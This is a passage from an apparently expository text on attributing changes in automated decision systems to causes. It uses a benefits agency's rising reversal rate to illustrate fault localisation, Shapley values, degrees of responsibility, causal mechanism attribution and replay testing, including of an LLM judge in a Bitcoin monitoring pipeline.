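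The larger tests mostly use simulated faults. Li and colleagues created 5,400 of these by changing real data proportionally, as PSqueeze assumes, which gives PSqueeze an advantage. They also discarded any simulated fault whose slice contained nearly the same cases as another slice, because no method could reasonably tell the two apart. Real caseloads contain many such pairs. The researchers also tested PSqueeze on 73 faults that they caused in a working demonstration system, where they did not assume proportional changes. It still did better than its competitors, though slightly worse than on the simulated faults.

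### Attribution for ratios

Reversal rates, unlike revenue, don't add up across slices. A slice can change the overall rate through its reversals or through its number of stops. Zhou and colleagues treat these as separate factors and use Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over all orders in which the factors could change. For ratios they use a faster variant, which moves all the numbers from old to new together in small steps and adds up what each one contributes. For the benefits agency it gives the following, in percentage points:

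| | From the number of reversals | From the number of stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | −0.6 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Self-employed | +4.6 | −1.8 | +2.8 |
| All | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |

The contributions add up exactly to the change of 4 points. Employees account for 1.2 of those points, although their reversal rate stayed at 4%, because the agency stopped fewer of them. The Berkeley figures are even easier to misread, because Zhou and colleagues attribute 6.8 points of the gap against women to department A, where women did far better than men. They warn that the biggest risk of their method is misreading such numbers as causes.

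Zhou and colleagues also tested whether better attribution helps to locate faults, using 135 real incidents at an online video service where operators had already identified the affected slices. The measure was the share of viewers whose video stalled. They took five existing tools and replaced only the part that calculates each slice's contribution. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of reported slices that are correct with the share of affected slices found, and equals 1 when both are perfect.

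| Tool | Original F1 | Best F1 with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| R-Adtributor | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| RobustSpot | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| HotSpot | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Squeeze | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| AutoRoot | 0.26 | 0.51 |

All five improved, three of them greatly, but the best scored only 0.51, so an analyst who trusted it would often look in the wrong place. Squeeze, the predecessor of PSqueeze, had scored 0.88 on Li and colleagues' simulated success-rate faults. The two tests differ in more than the origin of their faults, but a drop from 0.88 to 0.04 is a strong reason to distrust results from simulation alone.

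### False finds

Anyone who searches thousands of slices will find some that look alarming by chance. Suppose the agency examines 2,000 slices of 50 stops each, and the true reversal rate is 14% in every slice. The average slice will have seven reversals, but about five slices will have 15 or more, a rate of at least 30%. Staff who see only those five will probably find a plausible explanation for each.

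Some search methods produce many false leads. In one banking incident that Li and colleagues analysed, a method called Apriori found the correct slice along with 55 wrong ones. In another, it reported 17 wrong ones.

Pastor, Gavgavian and colleagues (2021), in *How Divergent Is Your Data?*, reduce the problem by ignoring small subgroups. Their tool, DivExplorer, lists every subgroup above a minimum size in which a model's error rate differs from its average. They demonstrated it on COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. With a minimum size of 5% of the data, the tool found that the rate at which COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending was 22 percentage points above average for African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences.

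DivExplorer listed 313 subgroups, many of them almost identical. Removing those where an added characteristic changed the error rate by less than two points left 51. The tool also gives each subgroup a t-value, which measures how far it is from the average relative to the variation expected by chance. The t-value is not adjusted for the number of subgroups searched, so a value of 3 is much weaker evidence on a list of 313 than it would be for a single subgroup. The five most divergent subgroups on the shorter list had values between 4.7 and 7.6, which are too high to be explained by the number of subgroups listed.

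A search that sets a minimum group size will miss faults in smaller groups. Li and colleagues describe an internet company whose staff spent an hour tracing a burst of errors to one slice and missed a second slice because it contributed only a small fraction of the errors.

### Checking a find on fresh data

The best protection is to test each suspicious slice on cases not used in the search. The agency could randomly split the June stops in half, search one half, and write down the slices it finds before looking at the other half.

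Suppose the search picks five slices, and each has another 50 stops in the second half. Because only five are left to test, the agency can use a less strict limit, such as 12 reversals. A slice with a true rate of 14% has about a 4% chance of reaching that limit, while a slice with a true rate of 30% has an 86% chance. The search picked these slices for their high rates in the first half, so those rates are likely to be too high. The rates in the second half are better estimates of how serious the problem is.

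Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the search, so small faults become harder to find. The agency could instead search all the June stops and test what it finds on July's, but it would have to wait for the July reviews, and a fault that lasted only a month would be gone by then. A random split also doesn't protect against errors that affect both halves. If one lenient reviewer handled most of the claims from a certain town, the town will have a high reversal rate in both halves, even if the software made no more mistakes there than elsewhere.

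### From location to cause

Even a slice that passes the test only indicates where to look for the cause. Li and colleagues say that the slices they locate "are not exact root causes of faults but only clues to them". In another of their banking cases, PSqueeze reported the faulty service and several others. Staff confirmed that the others were also behaving abnormally, but only because they depended on the faulty one.

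The right attribute may also be missing from the search. When transactions at a bank became slow, the researchers at first left out the return code, a number that records how each transaction ended, because it had 275 different values. Every tool they tried then gave a useless answer, and most listed nearly all the message queues as causes. PSqueeze at least reported that its best explanation fitted poorly. Once the researchers included all the attributes, PSqueeze traced the delay to a single return code.

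Overlapping groups cause a similar problem. If nearly all self-employed claimants renew on paper and nearly all employees renew online, the agency can't tell from the totals whether the reversals are related to self-employment or to the paper form. It has to look at the few people who break the pattern. If staff rarely reverse stops for self-employed people who renewed online, the paper form is the more likely explanation.

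Blau, Fariha and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, try to find where a disparity arises and what causes it together. Their system, ExDis, looks for subgroups where the difference between two groups is especially large, and for factors that affect the two groups differently within those subgroups. In a survey of technology workers, it picked out white people aged 25 to 34, among whom analysts earned about $10,000 more than back-end developers. It estimated that six to eight years of professional coding experience raised an analyst's pay by $44,000 but a developer's by only $10,000.

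To make such estimates, ExDis needs a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes can influence which others. It uses the graph to decide what else to adjust for, such as education. An expert can draw the graph or an algorithm can infer it from the data, but if the graph omits an important influence, the estimate may be wrong. For the benefits agency, the graph would have to show how self-employment, the new model version and the missing payroll data affect a claim's place in the ranking, which is largely what the inquiry is meant to find out.

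## Why a result can rarely be assigned to one decision or rule

The benefits agency now knows that its extra reversals came mostly from stopping more self-employed people. An official who has to account for June wants to name the decision or rule responsible, but any single decision has too little effect on the reversal rate to explain the increase. If staff had upheld one more stop, they would have reversed 699 instead of 700, and the rate would have been 13.98% instead of 14%.

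The 200 extra reversals are a difference between two totals, not a count of 200 identifiable cases. Because the agency always stops 5,000 claims, any change that moves some claims into the top 5,000 moves equally many out. Staff might have reversed 300 stops that the old system would not have made, while 100 people whose claims the old system would have wrongly stopped were paid as usual.

A rule is a more plausible cause than a single decision because it affects thousands of claims, but rules seldom change alone. This example sets aside the failed payroll feed for now and assumes that two other changes went live on 1 June.

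### Two changes at once

The agency gave more weight to its income-mismatch rule, which raises a claim's score when the claimant's declared income differs from the tax data. It also switched to a new tax-data feed, which reports some self-employed income late. A self-employed person who declared £900 may therefore appear in the tax data with no income. Such a mismatch seldom put a claim in the top 5,000 under the old weight, but it often does under the new one.

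Suppose the agency knows, perhaps from replaying the June claims, how many reversals each combination would have produced:

| | Old feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight | 500 | 540 |
| Heavier weight | 520 | 700 |

A but-for cause is something without which the result would not have occurred. To apply this test to a total, an analyst removes one change, keeps the other and sees how far the total falls. Without the heavier weight there would have been 540 reversals, so the analyst attributes 160 to the weight. Without the new feed there would have been 520, so the analyst attributes 180 to the feed. These add up to 340, although reversals rose by only 200. The heavier weight adds 20 reversals by itself and the feed adds 40, while the other 140 occur only when both changes are present. Removing either change eliminates those 140, so the test counts them twice.

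The but-for figures are still the right ones for deciding which single change to undo. Going back to the old feed would prevent 180 reversals a month, and restoring the old weight would prevent 160. The figures are wrong only if someone adds them to predict that undoing both changes would prevent 340.

Each team would have found the smaller figure for its change, 20 or 40, if it had tested that change before release without the other. Both 520 and 540 are within the agency's ordinary limit of 564, so each team could have truthfully reported that its change was harmless.

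### Shapley values

If the agency wants figures that add up to 200, it can introduce the changes one at a time and record how much each adds. The answer then depends on the order:

| Order | Credited to the rule | Credited to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, then feed | 20 | 180 |
| Feed first, then rule | 160 | 40 |
| Average | 90 | 110 |

The averages are the Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players. For $n$ changes, let $v(S)$ be the rise in reversals when the agency makes only the changes in the set $S$, and let $B_\sigma(j)$ be the changes that come before change $j$ in the order $\sigma$. Then

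$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\Big[v\big(B_\sigma(j)\cup\{j\}\big)-v\big(B_\sigma(j)\big)\Big].$$

With two changes, each is assigned the effect it has alone plus half of the effect they have only together, which gives 20 + 70 = 90 reversals for the rule and 40 + 70 = 110 for the feed. These figures are useful for dividing a total, such as the cost of compensating claimants when two teams' budgets must cover it. They don't predict what a repair would do. Restoring the rule's old weight prevents 160 reversals if the new feed stays and 20 if the feed is removed too, and neither number matches the 90 assigned to the rule.

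The calculation needs a count for every combination of changes, so two changes require four counts and ten require 1,024. The agency directly observes only one of these counts in any month. If it took the four counts from four different months, chance would also affect the results. A monthly count has a standard deviation of 54 when the usual variation between months is included, and each Shapley value would have the same standard deviation. The rule's value of 90 would have a margin of error of about ±106, so the agency couldn't rule out that the heavier weight had contributed nothing.

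The same averaging works for a single score. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, divide a change in a program's output for one person between the program and its inputs. Claim 48213 scored 0.83 with the new model and an empty payroll field. Suppose it would have scored 0.60 with the old model and complete data, 0.65 with the new model and complete data, and 0.70 with the old model and the empty field. The model then accounts for (0.05 + 0.13)/2 = 0.09 of the increase and the missing data for (0.10 + 0.18)/2 = 0.14. But with a cut-off of 0.79, the agency would have kept paying the claimant if either the model or the data had not changed. A reader can't tell from the 0.09 and 0.14 alone that both changes were but-for causes of the stop.

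### When either rule would have been enough

Suppose a claim matches both the flight rule and the income-mismatch rule, and either match alone would have put it above the cut-off. If the agency had switched off one rule, the other would still have led to the stop. Neither rule is a but-for cause by itself, although the two together are, which is known as overdetermination. If 100 wrongful stops are of this kind, an agency that switches off each rule in turn will still make all 100 each time, and may conclude that both rules are harmless.

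Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, build on a broader definition of cause, under which a result may depend on something only after other facts have changed. If $k$ is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the result depended on the suspected cause, its degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

For the doubly matched claim, switching off one rule makes the other decisive, so $k=1$ and each rule's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The standard example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five votes would have to change before any one of the remaining votes became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the winner has a degree of 1.

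As the 6–5 vote shows, these degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares. The difference matters for repairs:

| | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule is enough to stop the claim | Neither | ½ each | ½ each |
| Only the two rules together stop it | Both | 1 each | ½ each |

In the first case the agency has to correct both rules to prevent the stop, while in the second it can correct either one. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so an official who sees only those values can't tell whether the agency needs to correct one rule or both.

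The degree of responsibility also measures how little one decision contributes to an alert. With the wider limit of 686, thirteen of the 700 reversals would have to be removed before any other became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/14. With the ordinary limit of 564, the degree is 1/136. The stop and its reversal are the same in both cases, and the degree differs only because the agency chose a different limit.

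Which rule counts as a cause also depends on how the software runs its rules. If it stops at the first match and the flight rule comes first, the mismatch rule never fires, just as a stone that arrives after a bottle has broken doesn't break it. In Chockler and Halpern's analysis, only the flight rule is then a cause. Its degree of responsibility is 1, or one half if the analyst excludes unrealistic possibilities, such as the mismatch rule failing to fire on a claim that matches it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that people who agree on the definition may still disagree about which model fits the facts, and he thinks that is the right thing to argue about. An agency and its software supplier, for example, could disagree about whether the order of the rules is a relevant fact or an accident of programming.

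Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that degrees of responsibility correspond roughly to how people assign responsibility. These degrees don't account for what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, the responsibility someone should have expected to bear. Suppose the team that raised the weight thought the new feed had a 10% chance of running late. The alert needed both changes, so the heavier weight's degree of responsibility for it is 1, but the team's degree of blame is only 0.1. If the team should have known that the feed ran late, a court might well judge them by that knowledge instead.

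### When the world changes as well

Conditions outside the agency may also have changed. Self-employed people such as builders may have earned less in June, and their tax records would then correctly show lower incomes. A late feed, which is a fault, can produce the same pattern in the data.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wrong assumption can distort an estimate of a model's accuracy. The researchers used a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, customers really became less active. In another, a step that matches customers to their activity failed, so half of them wrongly appeared to have no activity. The researchers then estimated the model's current accuracy, measured by F1, without using any new outcomes. The table shows the average error of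 each estimate.

| What had changed | Assuming no change | Assuming different customers | Assuming faulty data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was true, but did worse than doing nothing when its assumption was false or when both things had changed. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes together on older cases with known outcomes, which generally gave better estimates in their tests. But an organisation can do this only if it recorded which processing steps failed, because the shift in the data alone doesn't show what caused it.

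### Swapping old mechanisms for new ones

When several parts of a system and its surroundings may have changed, an analyst can treat each part as a mechanism, meaning a process that produces one variable from its direct causes. For the agency, one mechanism turns a claimant's actual income into the income in the tax data, another turns that data into a decision to stop, and a third determines whether the stop is reversed or upheld.

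Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, start from a causal graph of the variables. The graph lets them write the old probability $P(x)$ of any combination of values $x$ as a product with one factor per mechanism. The factor $m_j(x)$ is the probability of variable $j$'s value given its direct causes. They then put in the new factors $m'_j(x)$ for some set $T$ of variables, and leave the rest alone:

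$$P^{T}(x)=\prod_{j\in T}m'_j(x)\;\prod_{j\notin T}m_j(x).$$

This hybrid gives the average that the target variable would have had, for example the reversal rate with the new feed and the old weight. Repeating the calculation for every set $T$ gives all the values the Shapley formula needs. The agency's table of four counts is the simplest example.

In simulations with two to five variables and a known graph, the method recovered the true contributions almost exactly when the researchers estimated the mechanisms with the right kind of equation. When they used a more flexible machine-learning model, the errors grew with the size of the change. Random variation can also make an unchanged mechanism appear to contribute, so Budhathoki and colleagues recommend first testing whether each mechanism changed.

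They also applied the method to 30,718 US census records from 1994 to find out why men earned more than women. It attributed almost the whole difference to the occupations men and women held at the same level of education, and almost none to differences in education or in pay within the same occupation and level of education. But their graph included only education, occupation and income, and the records had about 15 attributes. If one of the others affects both occupation and income, the result could be misleading.

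Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, extend the method to drops in a model's performance. This is a different question, because even a large drift can be harmless. The value of a set of mechanisms is now the change in average loss when only those mechanisms move from the old setting to the new:

$$v(T)=\mathbb{E}_{P^{T}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell].$$

Nobody has data from the hybrid settings, so the researchers reweight the old cases. If a kind of case is three times as common under the new mechanism, each old case of that kind counts three times.

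The researchers tested this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, which they trained on patients from the US Midwest and applied to the South. To create a known cause of error, they first removed some older Midwestern patients from the training data. The model's error, measured by the Brier score, was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method assigned 0.0108 of this gap, or 29.5%, to age. After the researchers added older patients to the training data, the gap shrank by 36.6%. This supports the diagnosis, but the difference between the two percentages again shows that the share of a gap assigned to a cause doesn't predict how much of the gap a repair will close.

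*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the same approach to models that outline structures in medical images. The mechanisms include the scanner's settings and the annotation protocol, and each one's contribution again depends on the order in which the analyst changes them.

### Testing explanations without a full graph

Few organisations have a reliable causal graph of their own system, but some methods don't need a detailed one. *ShapShift* (2026) mentions a method that only requires dividing the inputs into a base group and a group that depends on it. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, which avoids a detailed graph by testing explanations instead of calculating shares.

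Let $L_{00}$ be the model's average loss in the old setting and $L_{11}$ its average loss in the new one. Let $L_{10}$ be the average loss it would have on the new caseload if similar cases still turned out as they did before. The change in average loss is then

$$L_{11}-L_{00}=\underbrace{(L_{10}-L_{00})}_{\text{different cases}}+\underbrace{(L_{11}-L_{10})}_{\text{different outcomes for similar cases}}.$$

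This resembles the split into mix and rate effects, with the mix changing first. SHIFT goes further by asking whether either part did serious harm to any sizeable subgroup. For the second part, it tests the hypothesis that in every subgroup $A$ above a minimum size,

$$L_{11}(A)-L_{10}(A)\le\tau,$$

where the averages cover only the cases in $A$, and $\tau$ is the largest deterioration that the organisation is willing to ignore. The software uses half of the data to find the worst-looking subgroup and the other half to test it.

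If the test finds a harmed subgroup, a second stage tries to explain the harm with a change in only a few variables. Here the null hypothesis is that the proposed explanation is good enough, and SHIFT reports every explanation it can't reject. With little data it can reject few of them, so a long list may only mean that the sample was small.

In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, SHIFT detected harm from different cases in 94% of datasets and harm from different outcomes in 56%. The better of two older tests detected them in 46% and 26%. Even SHIFT missed harm from different outcomes in nearly half of the datasets.

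Such a test can direct an inquiry to a problem in the data. A model that predicted unplanned readmissions was 6.1% less accurate at a second hospital, and 15.4% less accurate in a subgroup of about two fifths of the patients. For both parts of the formula, SHIFT ranked the number of emergency department visits as the leading explanation. The researchers then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records in different ways. After they corrected this, the test no longer found significant harm from different cases.

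In a second example, Singh and colleagues took a model that predicts public health insurance coverage in Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana. SHIFT identified demographic variables and an affected subgroup. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables gave a score of 74.8, where guessing scores 50. Retraining the model for everyone gave 73.0. The margins of error overlap, so the targeted update may not be better.

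### What happens when the assumptions fail

Methods that swap mechanisms depend on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues describe two invented systems in which a model's error grows by the same amount. In one, $X$ causes $Y$, and a change in the distribution of $X$ accounts for the whole increase. In the other, $Y$ causes $X$, and a change in the distribution of $Y$ accounts for all of it. An analyst can't tell from the size of the increase which system produced it.

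They also ran their method with wrong graphs. In one test, only the relation between $X$ and $Y$ had changed. The method assigned the whole drop in performance to that relation when given the correct graph, but divided it between two mechanisms when the arrow was reversed. In another test, they changed how strongly a handwritten digit's colour was associated with its label. A version that ignored the links between variables assigned nothing to colour, although the model relied on colour.

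An incorrect graph can go undetected. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, simulated a shop's revenue and tested the 2021 method with deliberately incorrect graphs. When arrows were reversed, the method attributed the change to variables that had not caused it. A standard check couldn't have detected this error because the graph had an arrow between every pair of variables. When arrows were missing, the check could run but did not reject the graph.

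Reweighting also assumes overlap, which means that every kind of case in the new data occurs in the old data too. If the old tax feed was always on time, the agency has no past records with late income, so reweighting can't show how the old weight would have handled them. If it has 50 such records, and such cases make up a share of the new data 15 times as large, the estimate depends heavily on those 50 people.

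The methods also assume that no hidden factor affects several variables at once. Suppose the tax authority extended its filing deadline in June. Self-employed people would then have reported their income late through either feed, and the agency might have told its reviewers to accept estimates until the returns came in. An analyst whose graph omits the deadline will see changes in both the tax data and the reviewing, and will divide the rise in reversals between the feed and the reviewers. The shares will add up to the whole rise, with none of it assigned to the deadline.

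Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a map that covers both the organisation's software and the world outside it. An analyst would first find the responsible subsystem, then look for a fault inside it, and only then consider outside causes. The analyst may also conclude that the cause cannot be determined. When the scores are spread over several variables, they recommend investigating those variables in parallel instead of picking the one with the highest score. Their proposal is a research plan, and they haven't shown that organisations can keep such a map accurate.

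### Does the order matter?

Janzing and Blöbaum helped develop the 2021 method and also co-wrote the 2026 paper that criticises it. They object that when one variable causes another, the order is not arbitrary, so an average over all orders includes some that make no causal sense.

A shop that sells 100 units a day raises its price from £10 to £12. At £12, its existing customers would buy 90, but demand has also grown by five units at any price, so the shop sells 95. Daily revenue rises by £140, from £1,000 to £1,140.

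| Method | Credited to price | Credited to sales |
|---|---|---|
| Simple decomposition | £200 | −£60 |
| Shapley values | £85 | £55 |
| Following the causal order | £80 | £60 |

The simple decomposition blames sales for a loss because it ignores the effect of price on the number of units sold. Zhou and colleagues instead compare actual sales with what the old relation would have produced at the new price. If $p_{1j}$ and $n_{1j}$ are the price and sales on day $j$ of the new period, $J$ is the number of days, and $\hat f_0$ predicts sales from price using the old data, the contribution of sales is

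$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[n_{1j}-\hat f_0(p_{1j})\big]\,p_{1j}.$$

Everything else goes to price. In the example, this gives (95 − 90) × £12 = £60 for sales.

In simulations where both price and demand changed, the revised method came closer to the true contributions than Shapley values did. But the paper defines the true contribution as the one that follows the causal order, so Shapley values were bound to differ from it. That definition is also open to question because, although price affects sales, customers can start buying more before the shop changes its price, so demand can change first.

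The practical criticisms are harder to answer. With 30 observations per period, about a month of daily figures, the 2021 method failed to find the right causes even with the correct causal graph. The revised method needs correct causal links only where the analyst adds them to an ordinary decomposition. It now runs on more than 130 measures of an online marketplace and takes 1.6 seconds per analysis, about 400 times faster than the older method.

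Causal order doesn't help the benefits agency divide the increase, because the heavier weight and the late tax data don't affect each other. Zhou and colleagues accept that there is no uniquely correct division when causes are independent. The order of release doesn't provide one either. If the feed had gone live in May and the heavier weight in June, the monthly totals from April to June would have been 500, 540 and 700, and the heavier weight would have looked four times as harmful as the feed. With the releases reversed, the feed would have looked nine times as harmful as the heavier weight.

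### Are the shares only a convention?

Shapley values split the 140 reversals that needed both changes equally between the two. A critic could say that this is just a convention because nothing in the software determines the split. The usual reply is that Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy four reasonable conditions: the shares add up to the total, a change that never has any effect gets nothing, two changes with the same effect in every combination get the same share, and the shares for the sum of two results are the sums of the separate shares.

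That reply shows that the convention is consistent, but the shares still depend on what the analyst counts as one change. Suppose the feed runs late only because the agency changed both its supplier and its collection date, and neither change alone would have had any effect. If the analyst lists these separately, there are three changes, and each gets about 67 of the 200 reversals. The rule's share falls from 90 to 67, although the software and the claims are the same. A team could therefore make itself look less responsible by describing another team's work as several changes.

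Budhathoki and colleagues defend the shares as a practical way to choose where to look first in a large system, where many mechanisms change all the time and nobody can examine them all. This is a good argument for using the shares to set priorities, where a rough ranking is enough and an investigator will check the result, but it doesn't justify using them to decide which team was at fault.

With only two changes, the agency can report all four counts instead of using a convention. Anyone can then see that each change was nearly harmless alone and that undoing either would remove most of the rise. Ten changes would produce 1,024 counts, too many for anyone to make sense of, so the agency has to summarize them. It should then publish the list of changes with their shares, and give the but-for figure for any change it is thinking of undoing.

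## Testing a suspected cause

In June, staff observed only one of the four counts in the benefits agency's table, the 700 reversals with the heavier weight and the new feed. The other three describe what would have happened otherwise. The agency can investigate them in five ways, from weakest to strongest: matching dates, replaying recorded claims, reweighting logged decisions, withdrawing the suspected part, and assigning it at random. The weaker tests are cheaper and faster, so it makes sense to try them first.

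### Matching dates

To match dates, the agency needs a history of its changes and the date of every decision. Matching is most useful for ruling out suspected causes. If reversals rose among the stops of 1 June, a setting change on 10 June didn't cause the rise.

A match is much weaker evidence that a change was the cause. The agency's heavier weight, new tax-data feed and payroll feed failure all date from 1 June. Coincidences are common even without such a cluster. If an organisation makes one change a week on average, at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the week before any given shift is $1-e^{-1}$, or 63%.

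Staggered releases make the match more convincing. Suppose the new tax feed had reached the northern offices in June and the southern ones in July, and reversals had risen in each region the month it arrived. A national cause such as a postal strike wouldn't produce that pattern.

### Replaying the June claims

To test the heavier weight by replay, the agency restores the old weight and reruns the software to select 5,000 claims again, using the inputs it stored on 1 June for all 100,000. Suppose 4,200 of the selected claims are the same as the first time.

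| Claims | Number | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped with either weight | 4,200 | 440 |
| Stopped only with the heavier weight | 800 | 260 |
| Stopped only with the old weight | 800 | Unknown |

The replay shows exactly which claims the old weight would have stopped, but not how many of those stops staff would have reversed, because the agency kept paying the 800 people in the last row and nobody reviewed their claims. With the old weight, the total would have been between 440 and 1,240.

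The agency has to estimate the missing number. It could draw 200 of the 800 claims at random and ask those claimants for the same evidence it requests after a stop. If 25 prove they are entitled to the money, the estimate for all 800 is 100, give or take 37. The old weight would then have produced about 540 reversals, and the heavier weight accounts for the other 160. But people who are still receiving their money have less reason to answer a letter, so the true number of entitled claimants could be higher.

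Before changing anything, the agency should replay June exactly as it was. If the software doesn't choose the same 5,000 claims, something is missing from the record, and that could also explain any difference in later replays.

This check is especially important for software that contains a language model, which can respond differently to the same input. In *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues tested RiskTagger, which uses a language model to grade how suspicious cryptocurrency addresses are. They ran it on 40 addresses with a small substitute model. Adding high-risk tags to the inputs changed the grade of 21 addresses, but so did running the program again with identical inputs. Without the repeat run, the tags would have appeared to have a large effect.

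Some parts are harder to replay than a weight. To test the tax feed, the agency needs the data that the old feed would have delivered on 1 June. Tax data downloaded in August will include income that even the old feed didn't have in June, so using it would make the old feed look better than it was.

Replays of later months are also less reliable, because the recorded July claims are not the ones the agency would have had with the old weight. July's caseload includes people whom the old weight would have stopped in June and lacks some whom the heavier weight did stop.

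### Replaying a pipeline that monitors Bitcoin transactions

Chaughule and colleagues applied the same idea in more depth to a pipeline that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. One model scores each transaction and another scores the wallets linked to it. A language model then gathers evidence, another component retrieves regulations, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether to flag the transaction. A gate cancels the judge's flag if the regulations it cites don't support it. Finally, a fixed rule, the override, flags any transaction with a linked wallet that scores at least 0.90, whatever the judge decided.

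The researchers ran the pipeline again with the output of one or more components replaced by a neutral one. A judge that is switched off abstains, a gate lets everything through, and a rule never fires. They measured the effects in three layers:

1. Actual causes in a single case. This layer uses the but-for test and the degree of responsibility from Chockler and Halpern's work.
2. Average credit. This is each component's Shapley value for the probability of a flag. The researchers ran the judge five times per case because its answers vary.
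3. The route of a signal. Both the judge and the fixed rules use the transaction's risk score, so the researchers gave them different scores to separate the two routes.

For the third layer, let $F(a,b)$ be the probability that the pipeline flags a case when the rules receive the score $a$ and the judge receives the score $b$. The effect of raising the score from $s$ to $s'$ through the judge alone is

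$$F(s,s')-F(s,s).$$

Ordinary logs can't provide the first term, because in normal operation the rules and the judge always receive the same score.

The next table shows the average credit for flags in 120 cases. The 40 hard cases are transactions involving wallets with links to illicit activity, but only eight of these transactions were illicit.

| Cases | Override | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
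| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 legitimate transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The probability that the pipeline flagged a case was 0.587, and the override accounts for about 94% of that. The judge contributed only false alarms, most of which the gate cancelled. Yet the pipeline produces a written justification that cites regulations, which could lead an analyst to think the judge had decided.

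The third layer helps explain the judge's behaviour. The judge flagged nothing when the researchers showed it a score of 0.3 and everything when the score was 0.7, even though the evidence was the same. The pipeline's final flag rate moved by only 3.7 percentage points, because the gate rejected nearly all of these flags and the override determined the rest.

A simpler test would be to remove the judge and see whether accuracy falls. Chaughule and colleagues object that this measures only the average effect of removing the judge. It doesn't identify the cause of a particular flag, and it can't distinguish a judge that agrees with the override from one that copies the override's input.

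The first two layers can also give different results. In one variant, the override could clear flags as well as raise them. In eight combinations of case and model, the gate had already rejected every flag, so the override had nothing to clear and has no responsibility under the first layer. Under the second, its Shapley value is still −1/6, because the average includes versions of the pipeline without the gate. The first result suits an investigator who wants to know what happened in a case, while someone redesigning the pipeline may need the second.

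The study also shows how a replay can go wrong. In the first runs, the server cut off long prompts without warning, so the judge often returned no verdict and appeared to have no influence. When the researchers reproduced the fault on the same 120 cases, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of them, and the gate's credit changed from negative to positive.

The replays also started from saved evidence, which the first language model had gathered after seeing the scores. The evidence therefore still carried information about the scores when they were hidden from the judge. The researchers could pick the higher-scoring of two legitimate transactions about 80% of the time using features such as the number of wallet lookups. A replay that starts partway through a process misses any effect the suspected part had earlier.

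The main judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In test cases with readable facts, changing the score reversed 96% of its verdicts but only 15% of a larger Llama model's. On the anonymous Bitcoin data, every model followed the score when given the pipeline's normal instructions. The finding that the override determines the verdict applies only to this pipeline, and it doesn't show that those verdicts are accurate. In a separate test on newer transactions, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 legitimate ones, a difference that chance could explain.

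### Retraining on a different target

To test whether developers trained a model to predict the wrong thing, someone has to train it again, because a replay with a different setting can't show this. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues used retraining in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), a study of commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care.

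The study used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider enrolling the others in the top 45%.

The researchers first compared patients with equal scores. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected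 group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software didn't use race as an input, so the researchers examined the outcome it predicted, each patient's medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year because they received less care. An accurate forecast of costs therefore underestimated how ill they were. Outcome feedback that compared predicted with actual costs would not have revealed this problem.

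To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
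| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing only the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, which is strong evidence that the target mattered. Doctors had corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

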